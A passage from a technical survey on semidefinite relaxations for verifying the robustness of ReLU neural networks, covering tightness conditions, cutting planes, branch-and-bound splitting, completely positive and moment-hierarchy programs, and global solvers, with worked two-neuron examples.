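The semidefinite program always gives a valid bound, and sometimes the bound equals the true optimum. The optimal matrix P often shows whether it does.

### Testing a computed solution

If the optimal P has rank one, its first row lists the values of a real execution of the network. That execution attains the bound, so the relaxation gap is zero. If the execution's margin is negative, its input is a counterexample. Solvers return approximate matrices, so Zhang counts a matrix as rank one when its largest eigenvalue is more than 1,000 times the second largest. In the network with two hidden neurons, the true maximum of z₁ + z₂ is 2, but the semidefinite program gives 2.414. The optimal matrix has nonzero eigenvalues 4.91 and 1.5, so it fails this test.

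The semidefinite bound can be exact even when the solver returns a matrix of rank greater than one. For example, consider maximising ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which equals |x|, over x between −1 and 1. The semidefinite program gives the correct maximum, 1. Both x = 1 and x = −1 attain this maximum, and so does any weighted average of their two matrices. Interior-point methods converge to an optimal solution of the highest possible rank, so here they return an average of rank two whose first row has x = 0. The network's output at x = 0 is 0, so this solution gives the right bound but not an input that attains it. For this reason, Zhang calls a relaxation tight only if its unique solution is a rank-one matrix.

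A verifier can also run the network on the input in the first row. For the two-neuron network, this input is (1, 0), which gives z₁ + z₂ = 2, so the true maximum lies between 2 and 2.414.

### Why one hidden layer can be exact

Zhang studied a variant of the robustness problem in which the hidden layer's output must lie in a ball of radius ρ around a target ẑ. The problem is to find the input nearest to a given x̄, in the 2-norm, that satisfies this constraint.

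For one neuron z = ReLU(x), the argument uses the vectors E, X and Z that stand for 1, x and z in the relaxation. Once X is fixed, Z lies on a cap of the sphere whose diameter runs from the origin to X. If the point ẑE is above the cap, its distance from the cap is |ẑE − X/2| − |X|/2. The relaxation therefore allows X when

|2ẑE − X| − |X| ≤ 2ρ.

The left side is the difference between the distances from X to two fixed points, 2ẑE and the origin. Points where this difference is constant form a hyperbola with its axis along E. The semidefinite program finds the allowed X nearest to x̄E. The bound is exact if this X is at the tip of the hyperbola, which lies on the axis, and too low if X is on the side, where it is tilted away from the axis.

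When ẑ > ρ and x̄ is too low to reach the target, the tip is nearest if ẑ − x̄ < ẑ²/ρ. For x̄ = −1 and ẑ = 1, this condition is ρ < 0.5. With ρ = 0.4, the neuron must output at least 0.6, so the nearest input is 0.6. Its distance from x̄ is 1.6, and the semidefinite program gives the same value. With ρ = 0.8, the true distance is 1.2, but the program gives only 1.039. When ρ ≥ 1, x̄ itself meets the target, so both distances are zero.

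For a hidden layer with weight matrix W, each neuron contributes its own hyperbola. Zhang proves that the bound is exact if

ρ < ẑ_min/(2(1 + κ)) and ‖Wx̄ − ẑ‖∞ < ẑ_min²/(2ρκ),

where ẑ_min is the smallest entry of the target and κ = ‖W‖²‖(WWᵀ)⁻¹‖∞. The last factor is the largest sum of absolute values in a row of (WWᵀ)⁻¹. These conditions are fairly demanding. Every neuron's target must be positive, and WWᵀ must be invertible, which is impossible if the layer has more neurons than inputs.

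The two-neuron network meets the condition on the weights, with κ = 1. For x̄ = (0, 0) and the target (1, 1), the theorem guarantees an exact bound for every ρ below 0.25. At ρ = 0.2, the true distance and the bound are both 0.859.

### What fails in the two-neuron example

The query with the gap of 0.414 differs from Zhang's problem in two ways. It maximises a linear function of the outputs instead of aiming at a ball, and it restricts the inputs to a square instead of measuring their distance in the 2-norm. In this example the square causes the gap. Replacing it with the disc x₁² + x₂² ≤ 1 lowers the limit on |S₁|² + |S₂|² from 4 to 2, where S₁ and S₂ are the pre-activation vectors, so |S₁| + |S₂| is at most 2. Since z₁ + z₂ is at most x₁ + (|S₁| + |S₂|)/2 and x₁ is at most 1, the bound is 2, which is the true maximum.

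The disc limits the combined length of X₁ and X₂, so setting x₁ = 1 forces X₂ to be zero. The square limits each length separately, so X₂ can have length 1 and point away from the axis even when x₁ = 1.

### Why several layers are usually loose

Zhang explains the effect of depth with a second neuron that repeats the first, y = ReLU(ReLU(x)). Since this equals ReLU(x), the true distances don't change. But the relaxation requires the second neuron's output to be near the target, which restricts Z to a region bounded by a hyperbola, instead of the ball around ẑE that it had to lie in with one layer.

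When x̄ is negative and Z makes an angle θ with the axis, the nearest allowed X is at distance |Z| − x̄ cos θ. Tilting Z shrinks the second term by reducing cos θ. In the ball, a tilted Z must be longer, and for small enough ρ the added length outweighs this reduction. On the hyperbola, Z lengthens much less as it tilts. With x̄ = −1, a target of 1 and ρ = 0.4, the two-layer relaxation gives a distance of 1.433, but the true distance is still 1.6. For the same x̄ and target, the two-layer bound is too low for every ρ between 0 and 1.

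Zhang tested this on networks that classify handwritten digits, using the network's output on one image as the target for another. On a convolutional network, the relaxation was exact in all 1,000 cases when only the first layer was included, and in none with two or more layers. A smaller dense network showed the same trend, with most of the loose one-layer cases at intermediate values of ρ. Its first layer had 50 neurons and 49 inputs, so WWᵀ was not invertible and the theorem's conditions did not hold. The relaxation can therefore be exact in cases the theorem does not cover.

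### The 2025 tightness conditions

*Tight Semidefinite Relaxations for Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks* looks for similar conditions for the exactness of DeepSDP, which bounds a linear function of the network's outputs over a given input set. The paper proposes no new constraints and reports no numerical tests. It leaves out DeepSDP's constraints on pairs of neurons, because a bound that is exact without them stays exact with them.

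For a single neuron, the paper proves that the bound is exact if the midpoint of the pre-activation's range is at least zero. The bound can be loose if the midpoint is negative. For example, if x lies between −4 and 0, the midpoint is −2 and the neuron always outputs 0, but the program allows an output of 0.5 at x = −1. The result extends to a box of inputs when the weight matrix is the identity, because each neuron then has its own input and the problem splits into single-neuron problems. The two-neuron example is not covered because its neurons share inputs.

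The paper also wrongly claims that the bound is exact for any layer whose inputs range over a Euclidean ball, whatever the weights. A counterexample has three neurons with weight vectors (1, 0), (−½, √3/2) and (−½, −√3/2), no biases, and inputs in the unit disc. The largest possible sum of the outputs is 1, reached at (1, 0). In the relaxation, X₁ and X₂ can have length 1/√2 and be perpendicular to each other and to E. Every pre-activation vector then has length 1/√2, so each neuron can output half of that, and the sum is 3/(2√2), or about 1.061. The proof fails because it moves the output vectors onto the axis while holding fixed certain coefficients that depend on those vectors.

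A disc is therefore enough to make the bound exact in the two-neuron example, but not in general.

### The triangle's upper edge

Since most trained networks have several layers and most queries use a box as the input set, researchers have tried to tighten the semidefinite program with cuts. A cut is a constraint that every execution of the network satisfies but some relaxed solutions violate.

The simplest cut comes from the triangle relaxation. Batten, Kouvaros and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Layer-based Semidefinite Relaxations and Linear Cuts*, add the triangle's upper edge for every neuron. With pre-activation bounds l and u, the cut is

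P[z] ≤ k(P[s] − l) + ReLU(l), where k = (ReLU(u) − ReLU(l))/(u − l).

This constraint is z ≤ u(s − l)/(u − l) for an unstable neuron, z ≤ 0 for a neuron that is always off, and z ≤ s for one that is always on.

With this cut, the semidefinite program gives an exact bound on every linear objective in x and z for a single neuron, because the pairs (x, z) that remain form exactly the triangle. For an input between −1 and 2, the cut lowers the largest output allowed at x = 0 from 0.707 to the triangle's limit of 0.667. It also rules out the output of 0.5 for the neuron that is always off.

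With one cut per neuron, the combined program is at least as tight as both the linear program and the plain semidefinite program. This guarantee is useful because the plain semidefinite program can verify fewer images than the linear program, as Batten and colleagues found at radii of 0.03, 0.035 and 0.04 on a network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons. Their own program, LayerSDP, also replaces P with smaller matrices for neighbouring layers, but this doesn't change the optimum.

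The cut's effect on verified accuracy is harder to measure because the pre-activation bounds also changed between experiments. On the three networks from the 2018 experiment, the plain program certified 82%, 80% and 80% of images with interval arithmetic. LayerSDP certified 80% on each with the same kind of bounds, and 91%, 80% and 84% with tighter ones, so the improvement on these networks came from the tighter bounds. Lan and colleagues found larger gains on deeper networks with 100 neurons per layer. LayerSDP raised the share of images certified from 52% to 75% with five hidden layers and from 22% to 35% with eight, but they do not specify which bounds the plain program used.

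The cut does not help in the two-neuron example, because the relaxed optimum has z₁ = z₂ = 1.207 and the triangle allows values up to 1.5.

### Products of linear inequalities

If two quantities are non-negative, so is their product. The reformulation-linearisation technique (RLT) multiplies pairs of known linear inequalities, then replaces each product of variables with the matching entry of P. Suppose x lies between l and u, and a neuron z in the next layer lies between α and β. Then

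(x − l)(z − α) ≥ 0 gives P[xz] ≥ lP[z] + αP[x] − lα,

(u − x)(z − α) ≥ 0 gives P[xz] ≤ uP[z] + αP[x] − uα,

(x − l)(β − z) ≥ 0 gives P[xz] ≤ βP[x] + lP[z] − lβ.

These cuts limit the off-diagonal entries of P, which the plain program restricts only indirectly. For example, suppose x and z both range from 0 to 1 and have relaxed values 0.9 and 0.5. The limits on their squares allow P[xz] to reach 0.6. But xz cannot exceed z when x is at most 1, so the second inequality requires P[xz] ≤ 0.5.

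Lan, Zheng and Lomuscio (2022), in *Tight Neural Network Verification via Semidefinite Relaxations and Linear Reformulations*, add these three families to LayerSDP. They also derive cuts within a layer by multiplying one neuron's triangle inequality by another neuron's output. For two neighbouring layers of 100 neurons, the full set has 49,800 inequalities, compared with 100 triangle cuts for the second layer. To save time, they use only the cuts between layers, starting with the inputs that have the largest weights for each neuron. In tests on small random networks, the first 20% of these cuts brought most of the improvement. For two layers of 100 neurons, 20% is 6,000 inequalities.

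The table gives the percentage of the first 100 handwritten-digit test images that were certified. Symbolic bounds are tighter than those from interval arithmetic because they track how neurons depend on the inputs.

| Hidden layers of 100 neurons | Pre-activation bounds | LayerSDP | LayerSDP with 20% of the RLT cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | interval arithmetic | 60 | 82 |
| 5 | symbolic | 75 | 90 |
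| 8 | interval arithmetic | 22 | 56 |
| 8 | symbolic | 35 | 70 |

The RLT cuts helped more than the better bounds did, and combining the two helped more than either alone. On the five-layer network, an attack failed on 91% of the images, so verifying 90% leaves only about 1% undecided. The solver's time per image rose from 1,900 to 3,297 seconds on this network and from 7,119 to 10,800 seconds on the eight-layer one. The last row compares different queries unless the list of settings contains an error. The list appears to give a radius of 0.015 for the eight-layer network, while the LayerSDP result of 35% comes from a test at 0.026.

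None of the chosen cuts removes the relaxed optimum of the two-neuron example, but a product that Lan and colleagues rejected does. Since z₁ ≥ s₁ and z₂ ≥ s₂, every execution satisfies

(z₁ − s₁)(z₂ − s₂) ≥ 0.

They dismiss products of this kind as weaker than the condition that P is positive semidefinite. That is correct when a neuron is paired with itself, because the product is then a square, but it is wrong for two different neurons. In the optimal matrix of the example, the entries for this product add up to −0.207, so the cut excludes the matrix. Adding the cut lowers the bound from 2.414 to 4/√3 (about 2.309). The completely positive program of Brown and colleagues already includes this inequality, since it requires the product of any two of its variables to be non-negative.

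### Slope constraints between pairs of neurons

DeepSDP's constraint on two neurons,

(z₁ − z₂)(z₁ − z₂ − s₁ + s₂) ≤ 0,

removes solutions in which two neurons with similar inputs have very different outputs. In the extreme case, two neurons both compute ReLU(x) for x between −1 and 1, and the objective is the difference of their outputs. The true difference is always zero. The plain semidefinite program allows 0.5, because at x = 0 it can set one output to 0.5 and the other to 0, and the triangle cut permits this too. With s₁ = s₂, the slope constraint becomes (z₁ − z₂)² ≤ 0, which forces the outputs to be equal.

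However, the constraint is useless when the relaxation pushes both neurons to their upper limits. Each output vector is then at the top of its sphere, and the left side of the constraint works out to

¼(|S₁| − |S₂|)² − ¼|S₁ − S₂|².

By the triangle inequality for vectors, this is never positive, so the constraint leaves the bound of 2.414 unchanged. The constraint can affect the bound on a margin, because a margin usually adds some outputs and subtracts others.

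A network with N neurons has N(N − 1)/2 such pairs, or 124,750 for 500 neurons. The evidence that they help comes from Fazlyab and colleagues' random networks, so how much they improve verified accuracy on trained classifiers is unknown.

### Eigenvector constraints

Lan and colleagues (2023) start from the one direction per neuron that makes the quadratic program nonconvex. This direction, v, is the eigenvector of the matrix of z(z − s) with a negative eigenvalue. Let t be the sum of the variables weighted by v, computed from the first row of P, and let r = vᵀPv, which stands for t². In a true execution r = t², but the semidefinite condition guarantees only that r ≥ t², so r can be too large.

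If r = t² for every neuron, the bound is exact. With the values from the first row of P, z(z − s) can differ from zero only because P's entries for squares exceed the actual squares. An excess along a direction with a positive eigenvalue lowers z(z − s), and only an excess along v can raise it. When r = t², there is no excess along v, so z(z − s) is at most zero. The constraints z ≥ 0 and z ≥ s also make it at least zero, so it is zero and the first row is a true execution.

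Requiring r = t² would make the program nonconvex again. Lan, Zheng and Lomuscio describe another method that adds a nonlinear constraint and deals with it by solving a series of convex programs. The 2023 paper instead uses the straight line that joins the ends of the parabola r = t². If t lies between l and u, the cut is

r ≤ (l + u)t − lu.

Adding one such cut per neuron takes little extra computation, but on its own the cut excludes no feasible points. The paper computes l and u from the separate limits on each variable, which the program already uses to confine each variable's vector to a ball centred on the axis. A weighted sum of the vectors must then lie in a ball whose radius is the sum of the individual radii, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight, which is exactly what the cut requires. In the two-neuron example, with v scaled to (1.366, 1.366, 1), the relaxed optimum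 has t² = 6.6 and r = 10.1, so it already satisfies the cut, which allows r up to 18.1.

The cut starts to tighten the bound when the range of t shrinks, because the line then lies closer to the parabola. The paper's full method therefore splits these ranges in a branch-and-bound search. Compared with LayerSDP, it raised the share of certified images from 75% to 80% on the five-layer network and from 35% to 47% on the eight-layer one, but took a third and 40% longer per image, respectively. These gains must come from the splitting, or from other differences between the runs, such as the pre-activation bounds. The 2022 results with RLT cuts were higher, at 90% and 70%, but they used different pre-activation bounds, and the 2023 paper does not compare against that method.

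## Ways to turn the bound into a complete verifier

Cuts narrow the relaxation gap but rarely close it, so when the semidefinite bound is negative, the verifier often can't tell whether the property holds. A complete verifier must answer every query. It needs a way to shrink the gap as far as each query requires, a way to produce a counterexample when the property is false, and a guarantee that it terminates.

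### Counterexamples and termination

The first row of P contains an input, P[x], which always lies in the allowed box because the input constraint confines each input vector to a ball between the heights l and u. The verifier can run the network on this input. If the margin is negative, the input is a counterexample, whatever the rank of P. Suppose that in the two-neuron example the correct class has a constant score of 1.9 and its rival has the score z₁ + z₂. The semidefinite program gives a lower bound of 1.9 − 2.414 = −0.514 on the margin, and the first row of P gives the input (1, 0). The network's actual margin there is −0.1, so this input is a counterexample even though its margin differs from the bound.

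The candidate can also fail to be a counterexample when one exists. For the maximisation of ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) over x between −1 and 1, an interior-point method returns x = 0 in the first row of the solution matrix. If this output is compared with a constant score of 0.5, the margin is 0.5 at x = 0 but −0.5 at both ends of the interval. Restricting the problem to x ≥ 0 leaves x = 1 as the only solution, which is a counterexample. Splitting a query into cases therefore helps to refute properties as well as to prove them. Attacks, or a local solver applied to the exact quadratic program, can supply further candidates during the search.

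Termination is harder to guarantee, because many methods shrink the gap between the relaxed minimum and the network's margin at the candidate input without ever closing it. Let m be the true minimum margin, and suppose the gap is at most e. The relaxed minimum is at most m and the candidate's margin is at least m, so both lie within e of m. If m > e, the relaxed minimum is positive and proves the property. If m < −e, the candidate is a counterexample. A method that drives e to zero therefore decides every query with m ≠ 0, although it takes longer the closer m is to zero. If m = 0, the method may never terminate.

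### Splitting the phases of the neurons

Branch and bound avoids this problem if it splits on the phases of the ReLUs. It picks an unstable neuron with input s and output z and creates two subproblems, one with s ≥ 0 and z = s, and the other with s ≤ 0 and z = 0. It computes a bound for each and splits again wherever the bound is inconclusive. The search stops when every subproblem has a positive lower bound, which proves the property, or when it finds an input with a negative margin, which refutes it (*Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound*, 2022). Any sound relaxation, including the semidefinite program, can supply the lower bounds.

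In the two-neuron example, z₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), z₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and the true maximum of z₁ + z₂ is 2. Split on the first neuron. If it is off, z₁ = 0 and z₂ is at most 2. If it is on, z₁ = x₁ + x₂, and the semidefinite program allows z₂ to reach (x₁ − x₂ + |X₁ − X₂|)/2, where X₁ and X₂ are the vectors for the two inputs. The sum is then at most

(3x₁ + x₂)/2 + |X₁ − X₂|/2.

This expression is convex in X₁ and in X₂, so it is largest when both have length 1. Let X₁ and X₂ tilt away from the axis in opposite directions by angles a and b. The expression becomes

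(3 cos a + cos b)/2 + sin((a + b)/2),

and setting its derivatives to zero gives 3 sin a = sin b = cos((a + b)/2). The solution has cos a = 5/(3√3) and cos b = 1/√3, or angles of about 16 and 55 degrees, and the maximum is √3 + 1/√3 = 4/√3, about 2.309. Splitting on the second neuron as well leaves only linear functions of the inputs, none of which exceeds 2.

The first split does not improve the linear program's bound. With the first neuron on, x = (1, 1) gives z₁ = 2, and the triangle relaxation still allows z₂ = 1 because the second pre-activation still ranges from −2 to 2. The table also includes splits of the input box, discussed below.

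| Split | Semidefinite bound | Linear bound |
|---|---|---|
| none | 2.414 | 3 |
| phase of the first neuron | 2.309 | 3 |
| phases of both neurons | 2 | 2 |
| x₁ at 0 | 2.414 | 2.667 |
| x₂ at 0 | 2.19 | 2.667 |

A tighter bound means a smaller search tree. When the correct class has a constant score of 2.35, branch and bound solves three semidefinite programs, one at the root and one for each phase of the first neuron. With linear programs it must solve five, because it also has to split the second neuron when the first is on.

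Once every ReLU is fixed as on or off, the subproblem is a linear program over the inputs. Its optimum corresponds to an actual run of the network, so each leaf of the tree ends in a proof or a counterexample. *Beta-CROWN* (2021), which computes lower bounds by bound propagation, likewise reaches completeness when the search has split all unstable neurons. The bounding step must then enforce the sign constraints. For example, the minimum of z = ReLU(x) with x between −1 and 1 is 0, but the "on" case would give −1 without the constraint x ≥ 0.

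Phase splitting terminates even when the minimum margin is zero, because exact arithmetic can compute the optimum of a linear program. But the tree can have up to 2ᴺ leaves for N unstable neurons, as *Learning to Split* (2025) notes. Even a small tree takes a lot of computation if every node requires solving a semidefinite program. The order of the splits matters a great deal and is hard to choose well. *Partition-Based Convex Relaxations for Certifying the Robustness of ReLU Neural Networks* (Anderson, Ma and colleagues, 2021) proves that it is NP-hard to pick the set of first-layer neurons whose splitting gives the tightest linear bound.

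### Splitting the input box

A verifier can also split the input box into smaller boxes and solve a relaxation on each. Anderson and colleagues study this scheme for linear and semidefinite programs, and their journal version, *Towards Optimal Branching of Linear and Semidefinite Relaxations* (2025), presents it as a form of branch and bound. They prove that, for one hidden layer, splitting never makes the semidefinite bound worse. They measure how far a solution is from rank one by summing |Xᵢ|² − xᵢ², the squared distance of input vector i from the axis, over all inputs. For a box with side lengths d₁, d₂, …, this sum is at most a quarter of d₁² + d₂² + …, so smaller boxes force the vectors closer to the axis.

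The same geometry bounds the relaxation error. An input vector can tilt at most dᵢ/2 away from the axis, so the program overestimates the output of a first-layer neuron with weights wᵢ by at most a quarter of |w₁|d₁ + |w₂|d₂ + …. As the boxes shrink, the error goes to zero in every layer.

Anderson and colleagues show that cutting the range of one coordinate into equal parts minimises their limit on the distance from rank one. However, the limit does not always identify a useful coordinate to cut. In the two-neuron example, it falls from 2 to 1.25 whether the cut is through x₁ or x₂, but cutting x₁ at 0 leaves the semidefinite bound at 2.414. This is because X₁ already lies on the axis in the relaxed optimum, and only X₂ is tilted. Cutting x₂ lowers the bound to about 2.19, a bigger improvement than splitting a phase gives.

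This example also shows how termination can fail. Suppose the correct class has a constant score of 2 and the query is whether the margin is never negative. The property holds, with ties along the edge x₁ = 1. However often the verifier halves the box, one of the small boxes has the corner (1, 1). If its sides have length d, the relaxation can put X₁ on the axis at height 1 and X₂ at height 1 − d/4, a distance √3d/4 from the axis. This gives z₁ = 2 − d/4 and z₂ = 3d/8, which sum to 2 + d/8, so the relaxed margin is negative at every stage and the verifier never finishes. Splitting the two phases settles the same query immediately.

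The number of boxes is a more practical obstacle. For a 784-pixel image, halving each side of the input box once produces 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes. Input splitting suits networks with few inputs, such as controllers. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* describes phase splitting as far more efficient when the input has many dimensions.

### Splitting along eigenvector directions

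Lan and colleagues split neither phases nor inputs, but the ranges behind their eigenvector cuts. For each neuron, t is the value along the nonconvex direction, r stands for t² in the relaxation, and the cut r ≤ (l + u)t − lu tightens as the range from l to u shrinks. The algorithm narrows these ranges:

1. Compute limits on all neurons by bound propagation, and from them a range for each t.
2. Solve the semidefinite program with the cuts. If the minimum margin is positive, stop with a proof.
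3. Otherwise put the problem on a list of open problems.
4. Take the open problem with the lowest bound. If that bound is positive, every open problem has a positive bound, so stop with a proof.
5. Find the neuron with the largest excess r − t², weighted by the size of its negative eigenvalue. Halve its range at the midpoint, solve the two resulting programs, put them on the list and return to step 4. A program with no feasible point drops out.

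The paper proves that the bound always lies between the root bound and the true minimum, and states that the search can continue until it reaches the true minimum. An explicit estimate supports convergence, at least in the limit. On a range of width w, the cut allows an excess of at most w²/4. If λ is the size of the neuron's negative eigenvalue and the direction has length 1, then z(z − s) is at most λw²/4 for the values from the first row of P. Both factors are non-negative, so the smaller one, which equals z − ReLU(s), is at most w√λ/2. Halving the range therefore halves the largest error this estimate allows at the neuron.

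The ranges never shrink to a point, so the guarantee covers only queries whose minimum margin is not zero. The algorithm as printed would also run indefinitely on a false property, because it stops only when the bound is positive or the list is empty, and neither happens in that case. Running the network on the first row of each solution would fix this with very little extra computation.

Halving the range once can do very little to tighten the bound, because the midpoint is unrelated to the point where the neuron switches phase. In the two-neuron example, the direction for the first neuron can be scaled to (1.366, 1.366, 1) in the variables x₁, x₂ and z₁, which gives a range from −2.732 to 4.732 with midpoint 1. The relaxed optimum has t = 2.573 and r = 10.10. On the upper half of the range, the cut limits r to 10.02, so the split narrowly excludes this solution. But a slight rotation of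 the vector for z₁ satisfies the new cut, and the bound stays within 0.001 of 2.414, whereas splitting the neuron's phase would have lowered it to 2.309.

Lan and colleagues suggest capping the number of iterations in practice, as other verifiers use a time limit, but they do not give the cap they used. Their results imply that it was low, and that the method they tested was in effect an incomplete verifier with a short search. On the network with eight hidden layers, it took only 40% longer than LayerSDP, which does not search. It certified 47 of 100 images, while an attack failed on 86, so up to 39 images remained undecided when the search stopped.

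### Cuts in place of a tree

A search tree can grow exponentially because each split doubles the number of cases. In *A Sequential Framework Towards an Exact SDP Verification of Neural Networks*, Ma and Sojoudi keep a single semidefinite program and summarise each split in one linear inequality. Every execution satisfies P[vvᵀ] = P[v]P[v]ᵀ, where v now holds the network variables without the constant 1. The semidefinite condition only ensures that D = P[vvᵀ] − P[v]P[v]ᵀ has no negative eigenvalue. The equation also requires D to have no positive eigenvalue, which is a nonconvex constraint.

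Each round of the method works as follows:

1. Solve the semidefinite program and compute D. An eigenvector of D with a large positive eigenvalue is a direction in which the solution spreads out most. (The paper prints D with the opposite sign, which would leave no positive eigenvalues to find.)
2. For each such direction, find the range of its value by solving two further semidefinite programs, and divide the range into equal pieces.
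3. On each piece, a straight line replaces the parabola, as in the eigenvector cuts. Every execution satisfies the line's inequality for at least one piece.
4. Solve a linear program that looks for one inequality that holds on all the pieces but excludes the current solution. If there is one, add it.

The bound never gets worse from one round to the next. Ma and Sojoudi also claim that it converges to the true optimum as the numbers of rounds and pieces both go to infinity. They describe the method as exponential in the worst case.

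The proof of convergence is incomplete because it relies on the false claim that, with enough pieces, a cut exists whenever D has a positive eigenvalue. Maximising ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) is a counterexample. The solver returns the average of the executions at x = 1 and x = −1, which has a large spread. Any linear inequality that holds for both executions also holds for their average, so no valid cut can exclude it. The bound is already exact in this case, but the proof does not rule out that, in other cases, the method runs out of cuts before the bound becomes exact.

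The experiments used small networks that classify iris flowers. The maximum number of rounds was ten.

| Hidden layers | Pieces per range | Certified by the plain semidefinite program | Certified with the sequential cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 5 | 0% | 80% |
| 15 | 5 | 0% | 60% |
| 15 | 20 | 0% | 100% |

The percentages are multiples of 20 and the paper plots five flowers per network, so the sample seems to be five. On the ten-layer network, each flower took between 143 and 166 seconds, about 60% of it in the linear programs that search for cuts. These programs have a variable for every entry of P, which is why they become slow to solve. The final solutions were still far from rank one. In the last row, the diagonal entries of D added up to 70 on average, down from 514, but the bound still certified every flower because a verifier only needs the bound to have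 the right sign.

### The completely positive program

A complete method can also dispense with splitting and change the set of matrices. Brown and colleagues start from the encoding with s = p − q and pq = 0, and add slack variables to turn the remaining inequalities into equations between non-negative variables. The program has four kinds of constraint on the lifted matrix:

- each linear equation a·v = b of the network and the input set;
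- the square of each equation, (a·v)² = b², which is linear in the matrix entries;
- the entry for pq is zero, for every neuron;
- the matrix is completely positive (a sum of products vvᵀ with non-negative v).

This is exact because a completely positive matrix can be read as a table of averages for a random vector whose entries are never negative. If a·v averages b and its square averages b², its variance is zero, so a·v = b in every outcome. If pq is never negative and averages zero, it is zero in every outcome. Every outcome is therefore a true execution of the network, so the average margin cannot be lower than the minimum margin over true executions.

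If the matrix is only required to be positive semidefinite, the argument about variance still works, but the argument about pq fails because positive and negative values of pq can cancel. Brown and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to the fact that individual outcomes are no longer guaranteed to be non-negative.

The program's optimum is the true minimum margin, so in principle it decides the query. However, its solution may not be an execution. Brown and colleagues prove only that the solution's first row is an average of optimal executions, so for ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) it may again be x = 0. Recovering a counterexample would require splitting the matrix into its non-negative terms, and optimising over completely positive matrices remains intractable.

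The program is useful as a starting point for relaxations. The natural relaxation requires the matrix to be doubly non-negative, which means positive semidefinite with no negative entries. For matrices with up to four rows, this condition is equivalent to complete positivity. The relaxation includes the product cut (z₁ − s₁)(z₂ − s₂) ≥ 0, which lowers the two-neuron bound to 2.309.

Against this standard, the semidefinite program of Raghunathan and colleagues omits the squared network equations and the sign conditions on the off-diagonal entries. DeepSDP's constraint on pairs of neurons partly restores the sign conditions. Brown and colleagues equate this constraint with p₁q₂ ≥ 0 and p₂q₁ ≥ 0, which slightly overstates it, because expanding (p₁ − p₂)(q₁ − q₂) ≤ 0 with p₁q₁ = p₂q₂ = 0 gives only p₁q₂ + p₂q₁ ≥ 0.

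They compared the relaxations on 100 random networks with two inputs, ten hidden neurons and one output, using a mixed-integer program to find the true minimum. The doubly non-negative program was often exact. The programs of Batten and colleagues and of Fazlyab and colleagues were sometimes exact, and that of Raghunathan and colleagues never was. All three had median gaps orders of magnitude larger than that of the doubly non-negative program. Dropping the sign conditions from the doubly non-negative program produced relative errors between 243 and 51,000, and dropping the squared network equations produced errors between 63 and 40,000. The older programs do much better than these stripped versions because they include limits on the neurons that make up for some of what they omit. Because the networks were tiny, the experiment gives little evidence of how much computation the programs need.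 The number of sign conditions grows with the square of the number of variables.

### Higher orders of the moment hierarchy

The doubly non-negative program is the lowest level of a sequence of semidefinite programs. Brown and colleagues point to a construction by Parrilo in which each level replaces the set of completely positive matrices with a larger set that contains it. These larger sets shrink from one level to the next, and the only matrices that belong to all of them are the completely positive ones.

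A related sequence, the moment hierarchy, starts from the polynomial constraints. Order 1 is the ordinary semidefinite relaxation. At order 2, the matrix has a row for every monomial of degree up to two, such as x₁, x₁² and x₁z₂, so its entries stand for averages of products of up to four variables. Each constraint of the quadratic program also holds after multiplication by a square, which gives further conditions on the new entries. Higher orders exclude more values that could not be averages over true executions, and the bounds converge to the true minimum when the variables are bounded, as they are here.

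Higher orders also help with counterexamples. If the rank of the matrix stops growing from one order to the next in a suitable sense, the solution is an average of finitely many true optima, and linear algebra can separate them. The verifier then has the exact minimum and the inputs that attain it. If the rank condition never holds, the bounds may approach the minimum without reaching it, in which case a query whose minimum margin is zero stays undecided.

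Higher orders require much larger matrices. For n variables, the matrix of order k has (n + k)!/(n! k!) rows. The two-neuron example has four variables, so its matrix grows from 5 rows at order 1 to 15 at order 2. The digit classifier has 1,134 variables, so its matrix grows from 1,135 rows at order 1 to 644,680 at order 2 and about 244 million at order 3. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that higher levels scale poorly and suggest hierarchies that need less computation because they replace the semidefinite condition with simpler conditions. Another remedy is to build small matrices for groups of variables that appear together in a constraint. Azuma, Kim and Yamashita study such a sparse version at order 2 for networks with one hidden layer.

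### Solving the quadratic program directly

Since the quadratic program is exact, a verifier could hand it to a general solver that looks for global optima. Such solvers use spatial branch and bound, which splits the ranges of the variables and relaxes the products on each part. The usual relaxation of a product comes from multiplying the limits on its two factors. Applied to a ReLU network, it leads back to familiar ground. If a neuron's pre-activation lies between l < 0 and u > 0, then p is at most u and q is at most −l, so

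(u − p)(−l − q) ≥ 0.

Setting pq = 0 and q = p − s turns this inequality into p ≤ u(s − l)/(u − l), the upper edge of the triangle. Splitting the range of p at a point m > 0 works much like splitting a phase. On the part with p ≥ m, the inequality (p − m)q ≥ 0 becomes −mq ≥ 0 because pq = 0. This forces q = 0, so the neuron is on. So without stronger cuts, a global solver starts from the linear program's bound, which is 3 in the two-neuron example, and then uses a variant of phase splitting.

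The most recent evidence on global solvers comes from *GEAR* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which uses bound propagation from neural network verification to solve general nonlinear programs on a GPU. On 505 problems from two standard optimisation libraries, with a limit of 180 seconds, GEAR solved 421, compared with 401 for the commercial solver Gurobi and 364 for the open-source solver SCIP. None of the problems is a verification query, so the results are only indirect evidence about the quadratic encoding.

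These results are discouraging for that encoding. GEAR's advantage came from problems with few constraints and with exponentials, logarithms or trigonometric functions. Of the 18 problems that Gurobi or SCIP solved and GEAR did not, 16 were quadratically constrained programs with many products of pairs of variables, the same class as the exact ReLU program. On these, Gurobi searched thousands of nodes per second, while GEAR searched at most 207. GEAR solved none of the 26 problems with more than 1,000 variables, and the six other global solvers solved two in total. The digit classifier's program also has more than 1,000 variables, but it has structure that a general problem lacks, because the inputs determine all the other variables.

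Zhou and colleagues also ran a plain verification pipeline (bound propagation plus an attack) on the 505 problems, and it solved none. Verification only has to compare the minimum with zero, whereas a global optimiser must find the minimum and a feasible point that attains it.

Termination is again conditional, because Zhou and colleagues' proof assumes that the search finds good feasible points on small enough boxes and recognises small boxes that contain none. GEAR counts a problem as solved when the relative gap between its upper and lower bounds is at most 10⁻⁴, but a verifier built on it could stop as soon as the lower bound was positive. GEAR also accepts points that violate the constraints by up to 10⁻⁶, so the verifier would have to run the network to confirm any counterexample. It could leave a property undecided if the minimum margin was within the tolerance of zero.

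## Rounding errors and whether a computed certificate can be trusted

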